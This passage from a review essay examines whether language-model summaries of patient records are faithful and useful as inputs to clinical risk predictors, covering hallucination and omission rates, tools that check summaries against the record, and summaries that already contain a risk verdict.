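| PPICU → HiRID | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Within a single group, the version without summaries is usually the best or close to it. In HiRID, the summaries lower AUROC by 2 to 7 points, as one would expect if they leave out information that helps predict death. Across groups, the version without summaries is usually the worst, and the same pattern holds for the other tasks.

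This is consistent with the data processing inequality. A predictor trained on HiRID learns to use details of how HiRID's staff measure and record things, and those details can make its predictions less accurate elsewhere. Removing them makes the text less informative about HiRID patients but a safer basis for predictions about patients elsewhere.

One row of the table is hard to explain. A predictor trained and tested on PPICU scored about 0.64, lower than most predictors trained elsewhere and tested on the same patients. The best of several predictors scored 0.89 within PPICU. I would trust the general pattern more than any single number in the table.

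Another comparison suggests that some of the benefit credited to summaries comes from simply putting the record into words. Ji and colleagues also tried putting each record into a fixed text template before embedding it. In predicting deaths in PPICU, the template did as well as the summaries after training on HiRID (0.72 for both) and nearly as well after training on MIMIC-IV (0.71 against 0.72). The summaries had a much clearer advantage in predicting length of stay.

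Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much information the summaries lose, either with mutual information or by checking each feature against the record. They use prediction accuracy as a stand-in, and they say it is hard to tell exactly what the summaries keep. That is a reasonable choice for a system meant to move between hospitals, but a reader can't use accuracy to tell whether the creatinine value in a given summary is right or whether something equally important is missing.

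### Scores that a reader can add up

An older design gives the reader more. *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction* (McInerney, Dickinson and colleagues, 2024) describes a system meant to help intensive-care doctors notice early signs of cancer, pneumonia and pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs). For each of a patient's notes, the system asks a language model a question such as whether the patient is at risk of pneumonia. If the model answers yes, a second prompt asks for the evidence, and the model writes a short snippet. The summary is a collection of these snippets instead of a paragraph.

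A second model gives every snippet its own score for each diagnosis, without looking at the other snippets. A positive score raises the risk and a negative score lowers it. The system averages the scores and adds the average to a baseline b, which reflects how common the diagnosis is:

z = b + (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

It then converts z into a probability with the same formula that logistic regression uses.

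Suppose 20% of patients have pneumonia, so b is about −1.39, and the language model has written three snippets about one patient. The snippets and scores here are invented.

| Snippet | Score | Contribution to z (score ÷ 3) | Risk from this snippet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shadowing in the right lower lung | +3.0 | +1.0 | 83% |
| Fever overnight | +0.9 | +0.3 | 38% |
| Breathing comfortably without oxygen | −0.6 | −0.2 | 12% |

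The total is −1.39 + 1.0 + 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.29, which gives a risk of 43%. The doctor can see that the shadowing is the main reason the risk is above 20%. If she knows that the shadowing is an old scar, she can delete that snippet. The average of the other two scores is 0.15, and the risk falls to 23%. With Record2Vec she could also delete a sentence and run the predictor again, but here she can calculate the result in advance.

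Because the system averages the snippets' scores, an irrelevant snippet can lower the predicted risk. Suppose the language model adds a fourth snippet, "history of back pain", with a score of zero for pneumonia. The sum of the scores stays the same, but the system now divides it by four, and the risk drops from 43% to 36%. Adding the scores instead would avoid this, but McInerney and colleagues found that averaging worked better because the number of snippets varies so much between patients. They also noticed that the scores of individual snippets seemed too large, and suggest that high scores for strong evidence may compensate for snippets that contribute nothing.

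A model that scores snippets separately can't take into account combinations of facts from different snippets. For the invented patient in intensive care, a mean blood pressure of 68 is reassuring without a vasopressor and much less so with one, but the model can't adjust for this if the blood pressure and the drug are in different snippets. The doctor also can't see how the scoring model got from the words to the number, only that the shadowing scored +3.0. And she may not see every snippet. In the researchers' tests, doctors looked at no more than ten, starting with the most influential, while the prediction used all of them.

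Even so, the additive step barely reduced accuracy. When McInerney and colleagues gave their model sentences taken directly from the notes, it reached an AUROC of 0.795, compared with 0.796 for the best conventional language model they tested on the full notes. When they replaced those sentences with snippets written by a language model, the AUROC fell to 0.733. A conventional model given the same snippets reached 0.740, so most of the loss came from rewriting the record and very little from adding up the scores. However, the doctors rated 38% of the snippets shown to them as useful, compared with 26% of the original sentences.

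I think the additive model is the most informative of the three clinical designs for a reader who wants to know why a risk is high, despite its age and lower accuracy. It at least attaches a number to each piece of evidence. RASPER's summary leaves out one of the two inputs, and Record2Vec's summary contains everything the predictor could have used but doesn't show what mattered.

### How long the summary needs to be

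None of these clinical studies systematically varied the length of the summary while keeping everything else the same, but an education study did, Berthon and van der Schaar's (2025) *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*. In that study, one language model read a student's answers to a set of questions and summarized what the student knew. A second model used the summary to predict whether the student would answer new questions correctly. It saw the new questions but none of the earlier answers, so the design meets the bottleneck condition.

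With GPT-4o in both roles, raising the limit on the summary's length brought accuracy closer to that of a model reading all the answers. The researchers print one student's summaries at three limits. At 128 tokens, the summary lists "decimal operations" and "angle calculations" among the student's difficulties, and the second model gets two of four test questions wrong. At 256 and 512 tokens, the summaries distinguish between particular kinds of fraction, decimal and angle problem, and the model gets all four right. This is only one student, but the example suggests that a tight limit tends to remove distinctions within broad topics while keeping the topics themselves.

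The same could easily happen with a clinical summary. "Blood pressure was unstable" is shorter than an account of when it fell, how far, and what staff did about it. But length isn't the only thing that matters. In experiments by He and colleagues, larger summarizers wrote summaries up to 4.6 times shorter than smaller summarizers did, and their summaries still led to more accurate answers.

Berthon and van der Schaar report that the bottleneck usually lowers accuracy by no more than about 2 percentage points and sometimes raises it. Their fuller results are less reassuring. On simulated students, the accuracy of the language model Gemma 3 12B rose from 63% when it read all the answers to 79% when it used a summary, but its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.85.

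The model ranked the questions very well from the full set of answers, but it put the threshold between "correct" and "incorrect" in the wrong place. The summary improved the threshold but made the ranking worse. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the summary had improved the prediction and miss that it had also removed a good deal of useful information, so studies of clinical summaries should report both accuracy and ranking quality.

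Another advantage of simulated students is that the researchers know exactly what each one understands. When they gave GPT-4o a perfect description of a student, it predicted the student's answers with 98% accuracy, compared with 80% when it used summaries it had written itself. Part of that gap may be unavoidable, because a limited set of answers may not reveal every misconception. But swapping the models suggests that writing the summary is harder than predicting from it. Accuracy was 72% when a strong model wrote the summaries and a weak one made the predictions, and 65% when they switched roles.

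## Whether the summary is true to the record

When a predictor's only input is the summary, any error in the summary reaches the predictor. The case for readable summaries therefore depends on whether they are true to the record, which requires meeting two conditions.

Support means that the record backs up every statement in the summary. Coverage means that the summary includes everything important in the record. Each can take the form of a fraction:

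support = supported statements in the summary / all statements in the summary

coverage = important facts that the summary includes / all important facts in the record

The invented patient's summary makes five claims, about creatinine, lactate, the fall in blood pressure, the vasopressor and the recovery. All five match the record, so support is 100%. If the summary wrongly said that lactate fell, support would drop to 80%. Leaving out the vasopressor would lower coverage but keep support at 100%, because the other four claims would still be correct.

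Adams (2024), in *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, treats faithfulness and completeness as separate requirements for safe use. Clinicians who marked the errors in automatic summaries found both incorrect claims and critical omissions, even though the summaries copied much of their wording from the notes. The automatic quality scores then in use did not detect these errors.

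It is harder to check that a summary includes everything important than to check that what it states is correct. A doctor can verify that lactate rose from 2.0 to 3.4 by looking only at the lactate results. But with no clue in the summary about where to start looking for omissions, she has to go through the whole record, decide which facts matter, and look for each one in the summary.

She also has to decide what counts as important, and graders in research studies don't reliably agree on that. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two leading language models grade the importance of the same clinical details. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A different pair of models, using a written rubric, reached 0.66.

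### How often summaries contain errors

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) asked ten doctors in San Diego to try a summary tool built into their hospital's record system. The doctors commented on 147 summaries. Two reviewers sorted the comments and counted 46 mentions of missing information and 5 of hallucinations or other false statements. In one of those five, the narrowing of a heart valve was severe according to a cardiology note but moderate according to the summary.

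These numbers include only what the doctors chose to mention. Nobody checked all 147 summaries against the charts, so the true number of errors could be much higher. The tool ran on the original GPT-4 from March 2023, which had room for only 8,192 tokens of notes and summary combined, and 27 comments concerned such technical limits. Some of the missing information was probably in notes that the model never received, but doctors also reported that summaries left out facts from the notes it had summarized.

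Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 each summarize the notes from 100 emergency visits. Two trainee emergency doctors then compared each summary with its note. An inaccuracy was a statement that contradicted the note, and a hallucination was one that the note gave no basis for. The table shows the percentage of summaries with at least one error of each type.

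| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |
| Hallucination | 64% | 42% |
| Omission of relevant information | 50% | 47% |
| No error of any type | 10% | 33% |

The better model's summaries contained far fewer false statements but left things out almost as often. They were also shorter, with a median of 235 words against 370, which may be part of the reason.

Most of GPT-4's errors were minor. A senior doctor rated their potential for harm at an average of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7. One exception was a summary that didn't mention that staff had activated the hospital's emergency response for a stroke. Another attributed a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke when the diagnosis was migraine.

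That last error occurred because privacy software had removed words from the notes before the study, and GPT-4 filled one of the gaps with an invented diagnosis. Williams and colleagues sorted 48 hallucinations by type, and 15 of them were filled gaps. A hospital that summarized its own unredacted records wouldn't have this problem, so the 42% is probably higher than the rate it would see.

Doctors' own summaries contain errors too. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, showed emergency doctors two one-sentence summaries for each of 99 patients, without revealing that one came from GPT-4o and the other from the doctor who had treated the patient. The raters scored GPT-4o's summaries higher for accuracy (4.18 against 3.40 out of 5) and completeness (3.69 against 3.25). However, they judged both summaries against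 a fixed set of earlier notes, which may have counted against doctors who mentioned something they had learned from the patient.

### Why the rates differ so much

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates. Part of the spread comes from what researchers count. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the 1.47% comes from a study by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians examined 12,999 sentences. The 42% for GPT-4 is a percentage of whole summaries. If 1.47% of sentences contained a hallucination and the errors were independent, the share of 20-sentence summaries with at least one would be

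1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁰ ≈ 26%.

Errors also depend on the task. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used one model, Llama 3.3 70B, to summarize five kinds of text, and GPT-5 to label the errors. All the summaries came from the same model, so differences between the rows of this table don't come from a change of model.

| Source text | Length of source relative to summary | Summary sentences without support | Source sentences important but missing |
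|---|---|---|---|
| Chest x-ray findings | 1.6× | 6.6% | 9.3% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 1.8× | 4.4% | 11.4% |
| Notes from hospital stays | 6.7× | 6.1% | 48.6% |
| Private discharge records | 10.0× | 8.5% | 61.0% |
| Biomedical articles | 12.9× | 4.4% | 43.5% |

The rate of unsupported sentences varies little, but omissions are several times as common when the source is much longer than the summary. The definition of an omission exaggerates this difference. The private discharge records average about 359 sentences, so 61% of them is about 219, far more than a summary a tenth as long could include. Hospital notes are repetitive, so many of those sentences probably duplicate each other.

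Hallucinations sometimes outnumber omissions. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, from a hospital in Japan, reports 19 hallucinations and only one omission. Each hospital or designer would need to measure both rates on its own records. The best models now available are well ahead of the ones in these studies and probably make fewer errors.

### Checking each statement against the record

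Support is the easier condition to check automatically because the summary provides the list of statements to check. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a system that works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the summary into short claims, such as "the patient received a vasopressor".
2. It splits the notes in the patient's record into short facts in the same way, and a database stores them with their embeddings.
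3. For each claim, the system retrieves up to 50 facts that are close to it in meaning or wording.
4. A language model compares the claim with those facts and labels it supported, not supported or not addressed.

According to one summary, a patient needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The nursing notes showed that staff had inserted the tube for a procedure, so the system labelled the claim as not supported. The patient did have both septic shock and a breathing tube. Only the link between them was wrong, and a doctor reading quickly could easily miss that.

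To test VeriFact, three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 statements about 100 patients. On short claims from summaries written by a language model, the clinicians agreed with each other 88.5% of the time, and VeriFact agreed with their consensus 88.8% of the time. On whole sentences, the figures were 84.7% and 92.7%. These results don't quite show that VeriFact is better than a clinician, because a consensus is less erratic than one clinician's labels and so is easier to agree with.

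Most of the statements were also easy to judge because the record clearly supported them. When at least one clinician labelled a short claim as not supported, the clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. Leaving out the claims that all the clinicians labelled as supported is bound to lower this figure, but people do seem to find it harder to agree on errors than on correct statements.

VeriFact also treats everything in the record as true, including old mistakes that staff have copied from note to note. Chung and colleagues state that the system does not address omissions. If the invented patient's summary left out the vasopressor, every remaining claim would still pass the check.

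### Checking for what is missing

A simple way to look for omissions is to give a language model the source and the summary and ask whether anything is wrong. Fox and colleagues tested this on notes that AI software drafts from conversations between doctors and patients. They built 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, which was a missing, added or altered fact.

They then measured how often a language model scored the flawed note below the correct one. Across eight versions of the test, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions, where 0.5 is chance. Rewording the question made little difference. Having the model first list the facts in the conversation and then look for each one in the note helped more, which replaces an open search for what is missing with a check for each fact. Even so, the most sensitive version caught only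 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete notes.

A hospital record contains far more facts than a conversation does, and most of them don't belong in a summary. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses doctors' past summaries to learn which facts are important. It draws on 5,000 hospital stays with 2.9 million sentences of notes.

1. For each past stay, the language model GPT-5-mini compares every sentence in the notes with the doctor's summary and labels it as directly included, indirectly related or not related.
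2. A smaller model trains on those labels to estimate the chance that a doctor would include a given sentence. The researchers call this its salience.
3. For a new patient, the salience model scores every sentence in the notes and keeps the top 100.
4. A language model checks whether the new summary covers each of the 100 sentences.
5. The system shows the uncovered sentences to a clinician as possible omissions.

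Lin and colleagues compared OmitEHR with an otherwise identical pipeline that used GPT-5-mini to score importance. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote summaries of 25 hospital stays, and two doctors reviewed the top ten possible omissions from each pipeline without knowing which pipeline had found them. At least one doctor confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary from OmitEHR and 3.32 from the other pipeline. Both doctors confirmed an average of 2.84 from OmitEHR and 0.68 from the other pipeline.

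A newer summarizer also leaves things out. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out two years after the original GPT-4, and in 24 of its 25 summaries both doctors confirmed at least one omission that OmitEHR had found.

But the review can't show how many omissions OmitEHR missed. A stay has about 580 sentences of notes, and nobody had time to read them all. On a larger set of test patients, the top 100 sentences included only 52% of those that GPT-5-mini had labelled as related to the doctor's summary, so the system would never have checked the other 48%.

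The labels are only a rough guide to what doctors think. When two doctors labelled 300 of the same sentences, GPT-5-mini agreed with them moderately (kappas of 0.45 and 0.41), while the doctors agreed more closely with each other (0.65). Judged by the doctors' labels, the salience model ranked sentences by importance no better than GPT-5-mini did. The blinded review is stronger evidence for OmitEHR, although for each possible omission both doctors also read a short background note written by a language model.

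Past summaries are an imperfect standard too. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes against transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Doctors also don't write about a hospital stay to predict what happens next, so a summary can satisfy a clinician but omit evidence needed for the prediction. For example, a patient's circumstances at home may seem marginal to an account of their treatment but still affect whether they return within 30 days. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* lists psychosocial context among the things that AI scribes most often omit.

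Bedi and colleagues address a different problem, which is how many possible omissions to show. Their system, CARE, has a language model rate each source sentence for importance and for coverage by the summary. It then flags a sentence when

importance ≥ τ and (1 − coverage) ≥ γ.

Lowering the thresholds τ and γ catches more omissions but gives the doctor more to read. The researchers use labelled documents to choose both thresholds together so that, with 95% confidence, the system should miss on average no more than 15% of the omissions in a document.

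CARE stayed within the limit, but for the three longer kinds of text it flagged 62% to 72% of the source sentences, so a doctor would still have to read most of the original. For x-ray reports and conversations it flagged 26% to 29%. Because the limit is an average, at least one omission remained unflagged in 56% to 94% of the long documents. The guarantee also applies only to what the labelling model classes as an omission.

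### Uncertainty and emphasis

A summary can include the right facts and still change their meaning. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* examines phone calls about people with a type of heart attack. Several times, a doctor mentioned a drug that staff were considering or had ready, and the summary recorded it as given. The language model also inferred a diagnosis, brain dysfunction caused by liver disease, that neither doctor had mentioned. The inference was reasonable because the patient had cirrhosis and an altered mental state, but the summary did not distinguish it from what the doctors had said.

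A predictor or a doctor might treat "considering a vasopressor" and "started a vasopressor" very differently. If a summary changes the first phrase to the second, the doctor would see only the second. Doctors also make this kind of change. In one note that Fox and colleagues checked, "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis.

Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026), in *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, measured lost uncertainty separately from false statements and omissions. They generated 500 artificial one-day records of menstrual health, with fields such as sleep, heart rate and temperature trend. Each of three language models summarized every record for patients with three different prompts, producing 4,500 summaries. These records are more like the phone and sensor data in TimeSRL than discharge notes are.

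For records with missing fields or a low confidence score, the researchers counted claims about matters such as cycle phase or trends that had no hedging word like "may" or "likely". With a basic prompt, the average was 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell only modestly, to 0.26 when the prompt told the models to preserve uncertainty and stay close to the evidence, and to 0.25 when the models also received plain-language definitions of medical terms.

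The same instructions also changed the summaries' tone. A language model rated the summaries slightly more alarming with the stricter prompt, and less alarming once the definitions were added. No clinician checked these ratings or the other automatic measures. Searching for hedging words is also a crude test of whether a sentence expresses the right degree of doubt. The study is better evidence that prompts change certainty and tone than of how much harm these changes do.

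Emphasis is even harder to score, because a selective summary may contain no false sentences. The invented patient's summary could begin with the recovery in blood pressure to 68 and mention the rising lactate last. It could also say that lactate "rose steadily", although the record has only three measurements and could easily have missed a peak. A claim-by-claim check would probably accept both the ordering and the wording.

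### Different summaries of the same record

Ayadi and colleagues print GPT-4o's summaries of one record under each of their three prompts. The summaries have 92, 124 and 191 words, and the number of medical terms rises from 17 to 37. The shortest ends with encouragement and advice to rest. In the excerpt from the 124-word summary, GPT-4o interprets a normal heart rate as a sign that the body is "maintaining balance", and in the excerpt from the longest, it discusses how reliable the data are. Rewording the prompt may therefore change the information the predictor receives about every patient.

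Summaries can also vary when the prompt stays the same, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At zero, the model should always choose the most probable word, but results can still differ. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) describes five runs in which a model searched the same notes for identifying details at temperature zero. The number of false alarms ranged from 310 to 329.

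*Are LLMs reliable?* (2025) sets out two ways to measure such variation in clinical notes. A model writes ten notes from the same transcript, which gives 45 pairs to compare. The strict measure is the percentage of pairs that match word for word, and the looser one uses embeddings to estimate how similar in meaning the two notes in each pair are. *Reexamining zero-shot summarization* (2026), which draws on more than 28,000 summaries of general text, argues that evaluations should routinely include repeated runs.

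Neither measure is quite right for clinical predictions. Two summaries can differ in every sentence and still give the same evidence, or match almost completely except that one omits the vasopressor. *Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026) shows the second problem in a related task. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote several prescriptions for each patient, and their average similarity in meaning ranged from 0.88 to 0.94 out of 1 across patients. Yet the recommended intensity of resistance exercise was sometimes inconsistent or too vague to classify.

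A more useful test would be to summarize each record ten times and compare the predicted risks. Suppose eight of the invented patient's summaries mention the vasopressor and lead to a predicted risk of 32%, while the other two omit it and lead to 22%. The average is 30%, but a doctor who runs the system once would see either 32% or 22%, with a fluent summary that seems to justify it.

### What an error does to the prediction

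False statements can affect a score directly. In *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, a language model scored symptoms and wrote summary reports about interviews. Experts reviewed a tenth of the best model's reports and found invented statements that affected the scoring in 2.7% of those they reviewed. Most of these statements claimed that a symptom was distressing or disrupted daily life, which the interviewee had not said. The model had taken the idea from the scoring instructions. Anyone who compared these statements with the interview could find and correct the mistakes.

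A doctor can't find an omission by comparing each sentence of the summary with the record. Suppose the summarizer usually mentions vasopressors but leaves out the one the invented patient received. In the summaries used to train the predictor, patients with no mention of a vasopressor usually hadn't received one, so the predicted risk drops from 32% to 22%. The doctor reads that blood pressure fell to 58 and recovered to 68, which is true, and 22% seems about right to her. Her agreement doesn't confirm the estimate, because both are based on a summary that omits the vasopressor. She could add the drug to the summary and run the predictor again, but only if she already knew the patient had received it.

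A clinician can check a summary against the record, but even that is unreliable. In a small experiment by Bedi and colleagues, three clinicians searched for important information missing from summaries. Without CARE, which flags possible omissions, they spent an average of 11.4 minutes per document and found 50.4% of the omissions that GPT-5 had labelled. With CARE, 79.0% of the omissions were either flagged or found by the clinicians, in about the same time.

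## Whether the summary reports evidence or already contains the prediction

A summary that agrees with the record in every detail may still include the summarizer's own estimate of the risk. A summary of the invented patient could contain any of these sentences:

> Lactate rose from 2.0 to 3.4 mmol/L.

> Lactate that keeps rising on a vasopressor suggests that the tissues are still short of oxygen.

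> This patient is at high risk of death.

The lactate values are a finding, which a doctor can check against the laboratory results. The remark about oxygen is an interpretation that connects the finding to general medical knowledge, and the doctor can judge it from her own training. The statement about death is already the prediction that the predictor is supposed to make, so the predictor could repeat it, and the doctor would not learn how the summarizer reached it.

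*CHiLL* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in a system that asks a language model questions about a patient's notes. The answer to "Is the patient at risk of death?" would help predict death, but the question only restates the prediction task. The paper recommends questions whose answers someone can verify in the record, such as whether the patient has an enlarged heart.

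Some researchers want the text to include a judgement about the patient. *TRIAGE* (2026), which explains risk predictions from irregular measurements, grades a model's reasoning from 0 to 4. Reasoning that mostly lists data without identifying the main problem gets a 1, and a 4 requires "meaningful prognostic abstractions". This is a sensible standard for a second opinion but a poor one for a text that is supposed to show a doctor the evidence behind a prediction.

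### Local and global rubrics

Demirel and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much the summarizer's judgement contributes. They used EHRSHOT, a public collection of records from 6,739 Stanford patients, and 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. Three tasks concern hospital use, such as readmission, six concern new diagnoses, five abnormal laboratory results and one chest x-rays. Each record averages about 6,000 tokens as text. GPT-5-mini rewrites it, an embedding model turns the rewrite into numbers, and a logistic regression makes the prediction. Only the rewriting method varies, so differences in AUROC come from the text.

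In the paper, a local rubric is an interpretive summary that the model writes freely for one patient. The prompt asks for the patient's risk profile for a particular outcome, under five headings: a snapshot of the patient, risk factors, protective factors, unknowns that could change the risk, and a weighing of the evidence.

A global rubric is a single template used for all patients in a task. GPT-5-mini writes it by reading the records of 40 patients, 20 who had the outcome and 20 who did not, and listing the fields to fill in for a new patient. It then fills in those fields for each patient, writing "No data" where the record has nothing. The instructions forbid predictions and risk levels at this step.

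One of the paper's invented patients is a 72-year-old woman whose blood sodium has fallen from 138 to 131 in 24 days. Twelve days ago she started a thiazide, a drug that makes the body pass more water and salt. The task is to predict whether her next sodium result will be abnormally low. The global rubric lists her last three sodium values, the drug and its dose, and her kidney results. The local rubric lists much the same facts, but adds that thiazides lower sodium most in the first week or two and that her kidneys are working too well to be the likely cause. It ends with "Overall: elevated prior risk."

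Demirel and colleagues also made two plainer versions of the local rubric. For the first, a language model deleted interpretation and verdicts from the finished summary and kept the facts. For the second, GPT-5-mini wrote a new summary from the record, with instructions to list only relevant facts. The table gives the average AUROC over the 15 tasks.

| Text that the predictor receives | Trained on 10 patients per class | Trained on all patients |
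|---|---|---|
| Record written out, no summary | 0.609 | 0.699 |
| Local rubric | 0.701 | 0.772 |
| Local rubric, interpretation deleted | 0.687 | 0.770 |
| Facts-only summary | 0.662 | 0.737 |
| Global rubric | 0.649 | 0.763 |
| Global rubric, filled in by a program | 0.652 | 0.756 |

"All patients" means about 1,300 to 2,600 patients, depending on the task. The best competing method at that size was CLMBR-T, a model pretrained on the records of 2.57 million patients, which reached 0.725.

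### What deleting the interpretation costs

Deleting the interpretation lowers the score by 0.014 with twenty training patients and by 0.002 with all of them. Demirel and colleagues argue that a phrase such as "elevated prior risk" makes up for what the logistic regression can't learn from twenty patients. With two thousand, it can learn the connection itself, so the phrase adds almost nothing.

Even with twenty patients, though, about 85% of the local rubric's 0.092 improvement over the written-out record remains after the deletion. On average, then, the summarizer helps mainly by choosing and arranging facts.

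The results behind this average differ widely between tasks. The next table shows the effect of deleting the interpretation on the five laboratory tasks when the predictor has ten training patients per class. The column for GPT-5-mini alone comes from a separate test with no summary and no training. The model read the record and answered yes or no ten times, and the share of yes answers was its predicted risk.

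| Abnormal result to predict | GPT-5-mini alone | Local rubric | Interpretation deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| High potassium | 0.786 | 0.782 | 0.735 |
| Low platelets | 0.739 | 0.771 | 0.718 |
| Low sodium | 0.706 | 0.663 | 0.549 |
| Low glucose | 0.662 | 0.670 | 0.709 |
| Anemia | 0.530 | 0.584 | 0.620 |

For low sodium, the deletion lowers the AUROC most of the way to chance, and GPT-5-mini alone predicts better than the whole pipeline. In that task, the language model makes the prediction, and the logistic regression passes it on with some loss. A doctor who studied the sodium values in the summary to understand the risk would be studying the wrong thing, or at least only the information GPT-5-mini based its prediction on.

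Deleting GPT-5-mini's interpretation from the summary improves the result for low glucose and anemia, which the model predicts less well on its own. This suggests that the interpretation helps when the model predicts the outcome well on its own and hurts when it doesn't. The evidence is weak, since each result depends on twenty training patients and lupus doesn't fit the pattern. GPT-5-mini alone scored only 0.550 on lupus, yet deleting its interpretation lowered the result by 0.061.

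With all the training patients, removing the interpretation no longer lowers the score for predicting low sodium (0.740 with it and 0.745 without). It still lowers the score for low platelets by 0.026, so "almost nothing" describes the average loss but not the loss on every task.

The editing step also removes two kinds of statement. In the example of the 72-year-old woman, it deletes both the verdict and the remark that thiazides lower sodium most in the first two weeks. A doctor can look that remark up, and it explains why the prescription date matters. If most of the 0.014 comes from remarks of this kind, designers could keep them and drop only the verdicts. Demirel and colleagues did not test the effect of removing each kind separately.

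Deleting words from a summary also doesn't change which facts the language model selected for it. The edited summaries beat the facts-only summaries by 0.025 with few patients and by 0.033 with all of them, although neither kind contains a verdict. Demirel and colleagues suggest that the facts-only summaries lack useful cues, such as a note that an important test is missing. The model also wrote the original versions of the edited summaries to weigh the patient's risk, and it chose the facts for that purpose.

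These figures also do not show whether a particular system relies on the verdicts in its summaries. Demirel and colleagues trained a new predictor for each kind of text. The predictor trained on edited summaries does as well as the one trained on complete summaries, but the latter may still rely on the verdicts simply because they are there. A designer with two thousand labelled patients can avoid this uncertainty by deleting the interpretation before training, which lowers performance by 0.002 on average.

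Global rubrics still involve judgement, because GPT-5-mini chooses which fields matter using the outcomes of 40 patients. But it makes this choice only once for each task, and an expert can read the template before anyone uses it on a new patient. Templates that GPT-5-mini wrote from the task description alone scored slightly lower, at 0.632 with few training patients and 0.751 with all of them.

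An expert would need to read the template closely. The hypertension template calls for blood pressure averages over set periods, which are findings. It also calls for a count of "High/Moderate/Minor risk features", which comes close to the risk levels that the instructions forbid.

A language model can also write an ordinary program that fills in the template, so that no language model handles the individual patient's record at this step. The program always produces the same text from the same record, and its accuracy is within 0.007 of the original version's. Its AUROC is lower than that of a free interpretive summary, by 0.049 with few training patients and by 0.016 with all of them. That loss is modest, given that a doctor can trace each field in the program's summary back to the record.

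### Summaries that contain a risk score

Other designers ask the summarizer for a verdict outright. Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025), in *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, tested a summarize-then-classify pipeline on eight EHRSHOT outcomes. The summarizer that worked best, Qwen2.5-14B, receives a list of diagnoses and drugs with the patient's age at each. The prompt asks for a concise summary of the patient's risk profile, and the required format has these parts:

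- a risk category of low, moderate or high
- a risk score between 0 and 1
- items from the history that raise or lower the risk
- a justification of two to four sentences
- a flag for insufficient evidence

A small text classifier then reads this output and makes the official prediction.

In the paper's worked example, the task is to predict pancreatic cancer within a year. The patient's history includes a blocked bile duct, an infection of the bile ducts and abdominal pain. Qwen returns "Moderate" and a score of 0.5, and cites the blockage and infection as its main reasons. The classifier correctly leans towards cancer. Gao and colleagues describe the summary as interpretable, and in one respect it is, since a doctor can check that the patient did have a blocked bile duct.

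But the summary contains a prediction before the predictor runs. The doctor can't tell why those findings lead to a score of 0.5 rather than 0.3 or 0.8, and a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its score. The prompt also instructs Qwen to prefer "Low" when evidence is sparse. A low category can therefore mean either that the history is reassuring or that there is hardly any history, and only the flag distinguishes the two.

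With each patient's earliest eligible visit, the full pipeline has an average AUROC of 0.787 over the eight tasks, and a version listed as "Qwen only" averages 0.752. If that version uses Qwen's own risk score, as the label suggests, then most of the pipeline's ability to rank patients comes from the summarizer's score rather than the classifier. Readmission is an exception, with an AUROC of 0.776 for the full pipeline and 0.688 for "Qwen only".

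Gao and colleagues also tried a prompt that requests the same risk profile in free text, with no required score or format. The average dropped to 0.696. The missing score may not explain the drop, because the longer prompt differs in other ways too, such as including an instruction for Qwen to give recent events more weight. In the printed version, the free-text prompt for intensive-care transfer mistakenly lists lupus as the outcome, and the one for pancreatic cancer lists intensive-care transfer. Without those two tasks, the gap is still about 0.085, so the mistake doesn't account for the result, even if it also occurred in the experiment.

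The choice of facts changes with the question, even apart from the score. Gao and colleagues used software to sort the medical terms in each record and summary by chapter of the standard diagnosis list. In summaries for pancreatic cancer, hormonal, metabolic and mental health conditions make up a larger share of mentions than in the original record. In summaries for intensive-care transfer, their share is smaller and the share of nervous system conditions is larger. The same patient would therefore have two quite different summaries on the same day. That is reasonable, because different facts matter for different outcomes, but a doctor should not treat either summary as a general account of the patient. The comparison doesn't show whether the shift improves the predictions.

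The pipeline is similar to, but simpler than, the system in *MoMA* (Gao, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which was built for records that include images. One language model describes a chest x-ray, another merges the description with the clinical notes, and a third predicts how severe the chest injury is. The same design can start from laboratory results. In a test of screening for unhealthy alcohol use, the design reached an AUROC of about 0.75, compared with 0.64 for an older text model trained on the same patients.

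In one example in *MoMA*, the prediction from the notes alone was severe injury. The model that examined the x-ray reported no severe findings, and the prediction changed to moderate, which was correct. A reader can see that the x-ray finding changed the prediction. But an x-ray contains no sentences to copy, so any statement about it is an interpretation, and "no severe findings" is very close to the prediction itself when the outcome is the severity of the injury. A doctor would have to look at the x-ray to check that statement.

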